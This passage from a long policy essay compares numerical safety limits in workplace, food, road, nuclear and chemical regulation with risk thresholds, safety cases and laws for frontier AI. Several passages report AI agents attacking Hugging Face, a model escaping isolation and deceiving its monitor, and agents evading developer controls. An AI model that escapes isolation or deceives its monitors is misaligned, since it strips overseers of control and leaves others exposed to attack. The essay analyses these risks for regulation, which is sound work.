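The law thus made limits easy to adopt and very hard to revise, although the first limits were bound to be the least informed. An obsolete limit can be worse than none if employers treat compliance as proof that the air is safe. Numerical limits can be kept up to date, as Britain's revisions of its load line tables show. But the Board of Trade had to satisfy only expert advisers, whereas American firms and unions could challenge each change in court. That right protected them from careless revisions,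 but it also left millions of workers with the limits of 1968.

### Mendeloff's case for milder limits

The political scientist John Mendeloff argued in *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation* (1988) that OSHA regulated too few substances because it set its limits too strictly. A very strict limit is expensive, so firms fight it in court, and the agency spends years collecting the evidence it needs to win. Meanwhile it does nothing about other hazards. Mendeloff thought that milder limits on many more substances would save more lives for less money.

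Suppose that each of 20 chemicals kills 20 workers a year. In a decade, an agency can complete either five strict limits that each prevent 95% of a chemical's deaths, or fifteen moderate ones that each prevent 60%. By the end of the decade, the strict limits save 5 × 19 = 95 lives a year and the moderate ones save 15 × 12 = 180. But if the agency can complete only seven moderate limits, they save 84 lives a year and the strict policy is better. The argument for moderate limits therefore depends on how much faster an agency can complete them.

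OSHA's 1989 rule came close to testing Mendeloff's policy of setting moderate limits for many substances. OSHA took many of the new limits from the hygienists' list, which employers already knew and often followed, and covered hundreds of substances in one proceeding. Firms and unions sued anyway, and OSHA lost. This suggests that strictness was only part of the problem, and that courts would have demanded the same proof for a moderate limit as for a strict one. Mendeloff's policy would probably work only if Congress lowered the burden of proof for moderate limits.

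The simple arithmetic leaves out the risk that a moderate limit will turn out to be far too weak, as the British asbestos limit did, and that the agency may not revisit it for decades. Strict limits can also make firms look for better technology. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that in a few of its cases OSHA could have justified stricter limits if it had paid more attention to new methods of control.

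### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress required food additives to be safe and added a clause, named after Representative James Delaney of New York, under which no additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. Congress extended the ban to colourings in 1960. The clause in effect sets the limit at zero, so regulators do not have to consider how large the risk is.

This made sense when few substances were known to cause cancer and nobody could estimate the risk from a small dose. But a limit of zero becomes stricter as instruments improve. In 1958 chemists could typically detect an additive only at around one part per million, and within a few decades they could find parts per billion or even per trillion. Suppose a food has always contained 5 parts per billion of a carcinogen from its packaging. A laboratory that can detect nothing below 1,000 parts per billion would report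 none, while one with newer equipment would report a violation, even though the food is no more dangerous than before.

DES, the hormone in Morrall's table, shows how this happened. Farmers used it to fatten cattle. In 1962 Congress allowed carcinogenic drugs in animal feed as long as approved tests found no residue in the meat. More sensitive tests then found traces of DES in beef liver, and after a long legal dispute the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned it in 1979. The estimated risk to each person was only 3.1 in 10 million a year, but that amounts to 68 deaths a year in a population of 220 million. A regulator who looked only at the individual risk would have missed that total, so a small trace is not enough to show that a ban is foolish.

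Other substances carried much smaller risks, and regulators began to look for exceptions. The FDA tried to keep Orange No. 17 on the market because its risk was negligible, but in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled in *Public Citizen v. Young* that the clause allowed no exception for trivial risks. In 1992 another court, in *Les v. Reilly*, applied the same reasoning to pesticides in processed food. A different section of the law let the Environmental Protection Agency weigh risks against benefits for pesticides on raw food, so a residue could be lawful on a tomato but unlawful in tomato paste, where processing had concentrated it. The clause could also block a new pesticide with a slight cancer risk while farmers went on using an older, more dangerous one.

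Congress intervened where a ban would have been expensive or unpopular. When the FDA moved to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977, after it had caused bladder tumours in rats, Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. It dropped the label requirement in 2000, after researchers had concluded that the tumours arose from a process that does not occur in people. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause through the Food Quality Protection Act, which instead required "reasonable certainty" that a residue will cause no harm. The Act also required the EPA to add a further safety margin for children unless reliable data showed that they did not need it.

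The clause still applies to food additives and colourings. In 1990 the FDA banned the dye Red No. 3 from cosmetics and from drugs for the skin, because high doses had caused thyroid tumours in male rats. Food companies kept using it. Consumer groups petitioned for a ban in 2022, and in January 2025 the FDA revoked permission to use it in food and in drugs that people swallow. Food companies have until January 15, 2027 to remove the dye, and drug companies have another year. The FDA said that the hormonal process behind the rats' tumours does not occur in humans and that the evidence did not show a danger to people, but the clause required it to act anyway.

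Everyone knew that the dye was in the food, so better detection played no part in this last case. The clause was at fault because it treated any cancer in any animal as decisive, whatever the dose or mechanism. Yet a mistaken ban on a dye does little harm, because dyes add no nutrition and manufacturers have other colours. The clause also gave the petitioners a legal duty that the agency could not argue away, which a more flexible rule would not have done. The long delay shows that even an absolute limit may have no effect until somebody outside the agency insists on it.

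### Four miles an hour

The British speed limits for road locomotives are the usual warning against regulating a new technology too early. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, presents them as a lesson for AI regulation. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited any self-propelled road vehicle to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. It also required a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Lindsey calls the 1865 speed limits the world's first numerical ones, but an Act of 1861 had already set limits of ten miles an hour in the country and five in towns.

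The locomotives of the time were dangerous. They were steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons, and members of Parliament described fatal accidents and machines nine feet wide on roads only twelve feet wide. But Lindsey finds no scientific basis for the figures, and even in 1865 one member argued that ten miles an hour would be better than two in London, because a slow engine would block traffic for longer.

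By the late 1880s Carl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler had built light motor cars in Germany, but British law treated such cars like traction engines. The danger a vehicle poses in a collision depends partly on its kinetic energy, which is proportional to its weight times the square of its speed. A 14-ton engine at four miles an hour (14 × 4² = 224) has slightly more kinetic energy than a one-ton car at 14 miles an hour (1 × 14² = 196). Parliament had set its speed limit for the heavy vehicles it knew, and the same limit made no sense for a vehicle one-fourteenth of the weight. In 1896 it exempted vehicles under three tons from the old rules and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

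Two other criticisms of the Act have much weaker support. The first is that it served the railways and the operators of horse-drawn carriages, who wanted to suppress a competitor. Lindsey's source for their lobbying is a newspaper article from 2015, while the debates of 1865 record specific worries about horses and narrow lanes. These businesses may well have welcomed the Act, but that does not show that they caused it. The second criticism is that the Act made Britain lose its lead in the car industry. Lindsey reports this opinion but expressly declines to prove it. Cars were in production for only about the last ten of the Act's 31 years, so the Act cannot have held back an existing industry for three decades, though it may well have discouraged British engineers from developing cars sooner.

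### Radiation doses and the missing floor

Each of these limits failed because it was a fixed number. A goal-setting duty avoids this problem, but American nuclear regulation shows that it can be criticized for lacking a fixed number. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits radiation doses to 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem a year for members of the public. The rem is a unit of dose that reflects the harm radiation does to the body. For about 50 years the NRC has also required operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) below these limits.

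The duty follows from the linear no-threshold model, in which any dose adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. A common estimate is that one rem adds about 1 in 2,000 to a person's risk of dying of cancer. At that rate, someone who received the full 5 rem every year for 40 years would face an added risk of about 10%, a hundred times the level that OSHA treats as significant. Most nuclear workers receive far less, so the limit alone is a poor measure of how well they are protected.

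The model is hard to check at low doses. David Brenner, a radiation researcher at Columbia University, told WXXI News, in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), that researchers are looking for a very small increase in cancer, when about 40% of Americans develop it anyway. To detect an increase from 40% to 40.4% with reasonable confidence, a study would need two groups of more than 200,000 people each, alike in everything except dose.

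If every dose reduction has some benefit, only the word "reasonably" limits how far an operator must go. Suppose a $1 million shield reduces a crew's combined dose by 400 rem over the life of a plant, preventing about 0.2 deaths at $5 million per death. A second shield at the same price removes only another 40 rem, at $50 million per death. The duty does not specify which of these prices is reasonable. According to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), the industry has long argued that compliance is costly, slow and uncertain. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told WXXI News that the principle was a fair idea but had in practice forced companies to take increasingly stringent measures.

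In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and the duty, and to consider "determinate radiation limits". The NRC published its proposal on July 15, 2026. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the NRC kept the linear model because the evidence did not support a dose below which radiation is categorically safe. But the proposal would replace the continuous duty with a "graded approach", under which precautions such as dose monitoring and training begin when expected doses exceed a series of thresholds below the numerical limit, each set as a percentage of it.

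The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a rule that drivers on a 55-mile-an-hour road must also go as slowly as reasonably achievable. Most American states already require drivers to go slower than the posted limit when conditions demand it, which weakens the comparison. Nieh's complaint about uncertainty is more persuasive for a company designing a new reactor, which must choose the thickness of its shielding before any inspector has judged it. Nieh does not expect major changes at existing plants.

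Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues that the proposal contradicts itself. If the NRC still accepts that risk rises with dose, then letting doses rise towards the limit will cause more cancers, and Lyman thinks the only purpose is to save the industry money. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports the NRC's answer that the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. That answer is hard to reconcile with the linear model the agency has just reaffirmed.

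The NRC could have remedied the missing floor less drastically by keeping the duty and setting a price above which a reduction is no longer reasonable. At $5,000 per rem, for example, an operator would have to install the first shield, which costs $2,500 per rem, but not the second, which costs $25,000. Given the risk estimate above, this would value a life at $10 million. The NRC has long used such a price in its own cost-benefit analyses. A fixed price would need updating, like any fixed number, but it would give designers the certainty they ask for without making every dose up to 5 rem equally acceptable.

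According to The National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), the proposal would keep the existing dose limits but create a new process for extending some workers' limits in planned cases. The public comment period closed on August 31. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that in November the NRC issued a final rule on licensing hearings under the same presidential order. The radiation rule is still a proposal, and WXXI News expects it could take effect early in 2027.

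## Calculated risk as a legal limit, in industry and in proposals for AI

A regulator that wants to limit the chance of a rare disaster, such as a reactor accident, needs someone to calculate that chance, because no instrument can measure it the way a badge measures a nuclear worker's radiation dose. The usual method is **quantitative risk assessment**, which splits the disaster into smaller events, such as a broken hose or a jammed valve, that happen often enough to count.

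### Three accidents at one plant

Suppose a chemical works stores a toxic gas 300 metres from the nearest house. An analyst lists the accidents that could release the gas. For each one, she estimates how often it will happen per year and how likely it is to kill someone at the house, then multiplies the two figures. She adds up the results to get the neighbour's yearly risk of death from the plant.

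One accident starts when a hose breaks while a tanker is unloading. Suppose records from similar plants suggest that this happens once every 500 years per plant, and that the emergency valve then fails to close one time in 100. A large leak should therefore happen once every 50,000 years (500 × 100). The wind blows towards the house a tenth of the time, and gas that reaches the house has a one in ten chance of killing the neighbour, so a large leak has a 1% chance of killing him. The table adds two other accidents.

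| Accident | Frequency | Chance that it kills the neighbour | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| The storage tank bursts | Once in 1,000,000 years | 30% | 0.3 in a million |
| A hose breaks and the valve fails to close | Once in 50,000 years | 1% | 0.2 in a million |
| A pipe joint leaks | Once in 1,000 years | 0.01% | 0.1 in a million |
| Total | | | 0.6 in a million |

The plant's calculated risk is below a limit of one in a million, but the analyst assumed that the hose and the valve fail independently. If the owner neglects maintenance, a hose worn enough to break may well be next to a valve stiff enough to jam. If the valve fails one time in ten when the hose breaks, the leak happens once in 5,000 years. Its share of the risk then rises from 0.2 to 2 in a million, which brings the total to 2.4 in a million. A tenfold error in either of the other two frequencies would also put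 the plant over the limit.

The plant's own history is too short to reveal the mistake, but 20 years of records from 1,000 similar plants might be enough. The chance that none of those plants had such a leak is 67% if the first estimate is right and 2% if the second is right. The method therefore depends on having many plants that are similar enough to count together. It also depends on the analyst's list of accidents, since any accident she didn't think of isn't counted in the total.

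### The Dutch, British and American criteria

The Netherlands made such a total legally binding in 2004, when a government decree set one in a million a year as the highest risk of death that a hazardous plant may impose at a house, school or hospital. The decree followed an explosion at a fireworks depot in Enschede that killed 23 people in 2000, but officials had chosen the figure in the 1980s. The death rate was lowest among children of about 10 to 14, at around 1 in 10,000 a year, and officials decided that an industrial site should add no more than 1% to it.

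In Britain's nuclear industry, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. HSE applies the same two figures to the public near other hazardous sites. When a risk falls between the two figures, the operator must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

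At 2.4 in a million, the chemical works breaks the Dutch limit but falls in the British middle band. Suppose a second valve or a containment wall would cut the annual risk by 2 in a million for 25 years. If four people live nearby, either measure prevents 4 × 25 × 0.000002 = 0.0002 deaths. With a life valued at £2 million and a factor of ten to represent gross disproportion, the operator must spend up to £4,000, which might pay for the valve but not for the wall. If 500 people live nearby, the figure is £500,000 and the operator probably has to build the wall. The Dutch limit applies equally to one house and a housing estate, but its advantage is that the operator cannot argue that safety costs too much.

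The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its safety goals to judge whether reactors in general need new safety requirements, so a plant that misses a goal has not broken the law. In 1986 the NRC decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death. About 1 in 2,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the goal works out at 1 in 2 million a year. The NRC set a similar goal for cancer deaths.

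The NRC also uses a benchmark of one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation, which people can compare with experience. At least five commercial reactors (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) have suffered severe core damage in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough, because these reactors differed in design and regulation, but it suggests that calculated figures can understate the risk.

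Many countries use one in a million as the acceptable yearly risk to an individual. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* found that most regulators appear to have reviewed and copied thresholds from other industries or countries, so this agreement is weaker evidence for the figure than if each had chosen it independently. Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. The paper cites a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. British regulators accepted one in a million for dangerous goods in transit, a thousand times the frequency that Swiss regulators considered unacceptable for a fixed installation or tunnel. The activities differ, but hardly enough to explain the whole gap.

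### Seven teams and one ammonia store

A legal limit on calculated risk is only fair if different analysts get similar results for the same plant. Around 1990, eleven European teams assessed the same ammonia store, and their results differed widely. In a second exercise, the ASSURANCE project, which reported in 2002, seven teams analysed another ammonia store. Their estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed in some cases by a factor of a hundred or more, and they also disagreed about how far the gas would spread. However, the teams that calculated probabilities mostly agreed on which accidents were the most dangerous.

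These results support using risk assessment to decide what to fix first, since an error that affects every figure equally does not change their order. They count against using it to decide whether a plant is legal. In the earlier example, a tenfold difference in one frequency reversed the result, and here experts differed by more than that, so an owner whose plant failed one consultant's assessment could hire another who might pass it.

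The Dutch government therefore prescribed the method as well as the limit. Analysts must use the computer program Safeti-NL and a manual that specifies which accidents to include and how often to assume they happen. Two analysts who follow the manual should reach nearly the same answer, so a company gains little by changing consultants.

The prescribed method makes the answers consistent but not necessarily correct. If the manual's frequency for a broken hose is ten times too low, every plant that uses hoses will look safer than it is. An owner who maintains a plant unusually well also gets little credit under standard frequencies, just as a maker who used better iron got none under the French boiler formula. In practice, the law limits the result of an agreed calculation. That limit is still useful for keeping houses away from dangerous plants, because even a crude calculation can usually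 distinguish a small hazard from a large one.

### The operator's case for safety

On July 6, 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Workers had started a pump without knowing that a colleague had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the existing rules concentrated too much on prescribed equipment. He recommended instead that each operator be required to show the regulator that its platform was safe. Regulations of 1992 adopted this recommendation by barring a platform from operating unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

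*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a **safety case** as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Offshore, the operator had to identify the accidents that could kill many people, calculate the risks and explain how it would control them. HSE also expected the temporary refuge, where the crew shelters before evacuation, to fail no more than about once in 1,000 years. The safety case is thus a form of management-based regulation, but the firm has to persuade an outsider before it may proceed.

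No British platform has since had an accident on that scale, but none had before Piper Alpha either, so the record is little evidence of how well the policy works. A better-documented failure, from military aviation, shows how easily people can argue that something is safe if they look only for supporting evidence. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft with a safety case about a year old caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

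### How a risk threshold could govern an AI model

AI developers currently rely mainly on capability thresholds. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that companies setting these thresholds have mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely it was to do so. They recommend starting from a risk threshold. The company or regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, trace how a model could cause harm, and work out the capability level at which the risk would exceed that amount.

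For example, suppose a government decides that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. If 20 groups attempt an attack each year and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the yearly risk without the model is 2 in 10,000. A model without safeguards reaches the limit if it raises each group's chance by half, because that adds 1 in 10,000. If safeguards prevent nine-tenths of the additional successes, the developer can release a model that, without them, would raise each group's chance to six times its original level.

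The result depends heavily on the number of groups. With 200 groups instead of 20, a model reaches the limit by raising each group's chance by only 5%. The developer knows most about what its model can do, while the government's intelligence services know more about the groups, so neither can do the calculation well alone.

A limit on risk must also define what it counts. Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and her co-authors prefer to count the absolute increase in risk, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But it is unclear whether the baseline should include the risk from rival models. If it does, each company can argue that its own model adds little risk because competitors are about to release something just as dangerous. Measuring risk over one year would suit company planning but could miss a weapon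 that takes several years to build.

Separate limits for separate dangers also add up. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the permitted total about the same. If a law allowed an AI model a risk of 1 in 10,000 each from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, the public could face a total risk of 3 in 10,000.

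The best argument for a risk threshold is that it makes an existing choice public. A company that releases a powerful model already accepts some risk on behalf of other people, usually without saying how much. If it must state the figure in advance, it cannot decide after a bad test result that the risk was acceptable. Measuring different risks in the same unit of harm also allows a regulator to compare the money spent on preventing cyberattacks with the money spent on preventing biological attacks. And the limit need not change when a new kind of safeguard appears, because it does not specify which safeguards a company must use.

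The main argument against it is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably, and better mathematics cannot fix this because the evidence for AI is weaker. The chemical plant's figures came from hoses and valves that engineers have used for decades in thousands of similar plants. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. Much of the danger also comes from people who mean to do harm. An attacker who finds one method blocked can try another, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future attacks.

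A threshold could even make the estimates worse. A company that has to stay below a certain figure has a reason to produce a low estimate, and with so much uncertainty it can do so without obviously lying. Koessler and her co-authors suggest asking separate outside assessors about each step of an attack, so that no one assessor controls the total. This would make manipulation harder, but multiplying the assessors' estimates could still give the wrong total if the steps are related, like the hose and the valve. The regulator may have to make its own estimate as well.

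For these reasons they recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeded one might have to notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to stop the release. This is a sensible use of a rough number, but unless somebody actually has that power, the threshold only prompts a notification and is not a limit. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that appears too lax if the company doubts the risk estimate or thinks the capability is very beneficial. Without an outside check, a company could usually justify keeping the threshold on one of these grounds.

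### What the experts supported

In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). They invited 379 people from government, companies, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. Answers were on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The table shortens some of the statements on risk thresholds and gives the average response to each.

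| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before release | 1.49 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| A lack of reliable estimation methods makes thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
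| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |

The experts wanted a defined level of unacceptable risk, but on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that crossing it should prevent a release. These answers are consistent only if "unacceptable" refers to an estimate that might be wrong. Strong disagreement can also produce an average of zero, but opinions on this statement were not among the five most divided in the survey.

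Respondents were more confident about who should set thresholds. They firmly rejected leaving the choice to companies alone (−1.43), mildly rejected leaving it to governments alone (−0.42), and favoured panels with a range of members (1.08). They also supported something like the British system, with a lower level at which risk is broadly acceptable (0.91) and a goal-setting duty between the two levels (0.90). Yet they were neutral (0.02) on another statement proposing exactly two tiers of threshold, which suggests that some answers depended on the wording.

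Participants from private companies were less keen to base capability thresholds on risk, averaging −0.08 compared with 0.70 for everyone else. They may know better how unreliable the risk estimates are, or they may prefer thresholds they can set themselves. Schuett and colleagues concede that the survey never directly asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and that its questions may have implied they were. The results are therefore better evidence of which kind of threshold experts prefer than of whether AI needs thresholds.

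### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Some researchers have tried to produce the missing estimates. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median biosecurity expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that an AI model could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Most experts did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030, but tests indicated that one already had by the time the study appeared.

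These figures show that a threshold for individual risk would fail to rule out the danger that most worries people about AI, a single event that kills on a vast scale. For an epidemic with exactly 100,000 deaths, the increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean 1,200 expected deaths a year. Spread over the world's population, that is about 1 in 7 million per person, well within the Dutch limit for an individual. But 1.2% is 12,000 times the most lenient frequency quoted earlier as acceptable for an accident with 1,000 deaths.

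In 2025 the AI safety organisation SaferAI took a more detailed approach to cyberattacks. It built nine models that divide an attack into steps, then asked experts how an AI system's scores on two tests would affect the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Computer simulations combined the answers into ranges of estimates. The method resembles the one for the chemical plant, and critics can dispute one step at a time. But SaferAI relied on judgements about how test scores relate to real crimes, some of them from language models imitating experts, whereas the chemical analyst would have used failure records.

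Estimates of the most extreme harm are even less reliable. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among forecasters with an excellent record on shorter-term questions was 0.38%, about eight times lower. Months of discussion hardly reduced the gap. The ammonia teams disagreed by more than this about some accidents, but they could at least consult records of real leaks.

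Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find difficulties well before the calculation. An assessment normally begins by defining what a system is for and where people will use it, but a general-purpose model has no single use, and its abilities depend on the instructions, tools and other software that people combine with it. Ziosi and colleagues also report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. In the chemical works example, this is like adding up the risks before finishing the list of accidents.

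They sort the open problems into three groups, according to whether scientists disagree, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or organisations fail to do what everyone recommends. The difference matters for regulation because a law could already require companies to list foreseeable misuses, but it cannot require a reliable probability when nobody knows how to calculate one.

### Safety cases before training continues

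A safety case can include evidence that is hard to express as a probability, which makes it attractive for AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer might use. The developer could argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted even though it is capable of causing one. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible. The first is the simplest to test, but it becomes unavailable as models improve.

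On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed using such arguments during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues with reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI aspires to make these documents full safety cases, but says the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because new abilities emerge at each level of development. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company.

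Parts of the proposal address the weakness that the Nimrod review exposed. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that a colleague who did not help draft the case must look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority safety alert, training stops automatically. The company must also have a plan to pause the affected runs if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case.

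By November 18, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm. It also acknowledges that an incident in July, when the company's AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, showed that isolating a model from the internet is not enough by itself. If three layers each failed independently one time in 100, all three would fail together one time in a million. But a model capable of escaping its isolated environment may also be better at deceiving the system that monitors it. As with the hose and the valve, multiplying the separate chances could then make the whole system look far safer than it is.

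Outside scrutiny remains the largest difference from the offshore regime. The guidelines would give auditors enough access to check a case, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether training continues, whereas HSE can refuse to accept an oil company's case. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has since proposed that developers agree on shared norms for testing one another's kind of model and for looking for flaws in the safety cases (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). On November 30 the company also called for industry-wide limits on capability. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that it cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. British shipowners made a similar complaint about foreign competitors before governments agreed on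 a common load line.

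## The thresholds now applied to AI and whether they can be measured

No government has set the industry-wide limit on capability that OpenAI called for in November 2026. Several laws set numerical thresholds for the most powerful models, and the leading developers have written capability thresholds into their own policies. The quantity used in the laws is easy to count but only loosely related to danger. The companies' thresholds describe the danger more directly but are much harder to test.

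### The numbers in four laws

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* still gave that figure in its text dated July 27, 2026. California, New York and Illinois use a number ten times as high, and their laws are nearly identical because New York and Illinois copied much of California's. The state figures below come from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act; the New York State Assembly's amending bill (2026); and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The number of days in the EU column comes from a voluntary code of practice, as summarised in BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

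| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Annual revenue at which heavier duties begin | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | No number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as California | Same as California |
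| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay"; in the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
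| Effect of crossing the computation number | Triggers duties | Triggers duties | Triggers duties | Triggers duties |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties in force since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | In force from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |

These numbers trigger duties rather than set caps, so a company may train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP as long as it performs those duties. In the EU, it must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks and protect the model against theft. In the three states, it must publish a short report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical incidents. A company there with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Illinois requires a yearly independent audit as well.

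The figures of 50 people and $1 billion only define which risks a company has to consider. They are not risk thresholds, because the laws attach no probability to them. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", which could mean one chance in ten or one in 10,000.

The reporting deadlines also cover fewer incidents than they seem to. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's computers, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control unless someone was hurt. The developer might have to report the incident under a separate category, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The reports go to state officials and are exempt from public-records laws, so they are not mandatory disclosure in the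 sense used here. The public gets an anonymised summary once a year.

The revenue test limits the heavy duties to a small number of companies, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts at about five to eight. But the test also leaves out a new company that has raised billions from investors and sold nothing. Such a company could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP without writing a safety framework. It would still have to report incidents, but the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers. New York's original test would probably have covered it, because that test depended on computation instead of revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the amendment replaced the test and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to their present levels. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue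 for the smallest company that could face it and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion, which the EU could fine $600 million.

New York also dropped a ban on large developers releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was in the version its legislature passed in 2025 but not in the one Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. The signed version does forbid large developers to operate in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement mostly lists owners, addresses and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later, according to the National Law Review, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law.

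Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The decision depends on a judgement about that particular model, so the power resembles the goal-setting duties of British law more than a fixed limit such as a ship's load line.

In the United States, a comparable power has only been proposed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would create one and override state AI laws. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same 10²⁶ figure as the states. It originally would have barred states from adding requirements on audits and incident reports, but its Democratic sponsor changed it in November to preserve stricter state laws, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame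 and colleagues, 2026) adds that her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes. Neither bill had become law by December 1.

### Counting computation before release

A developer can estimate how much computation a model will need before training starts. For a typical language model, a common approximation is

C = 6*ND*

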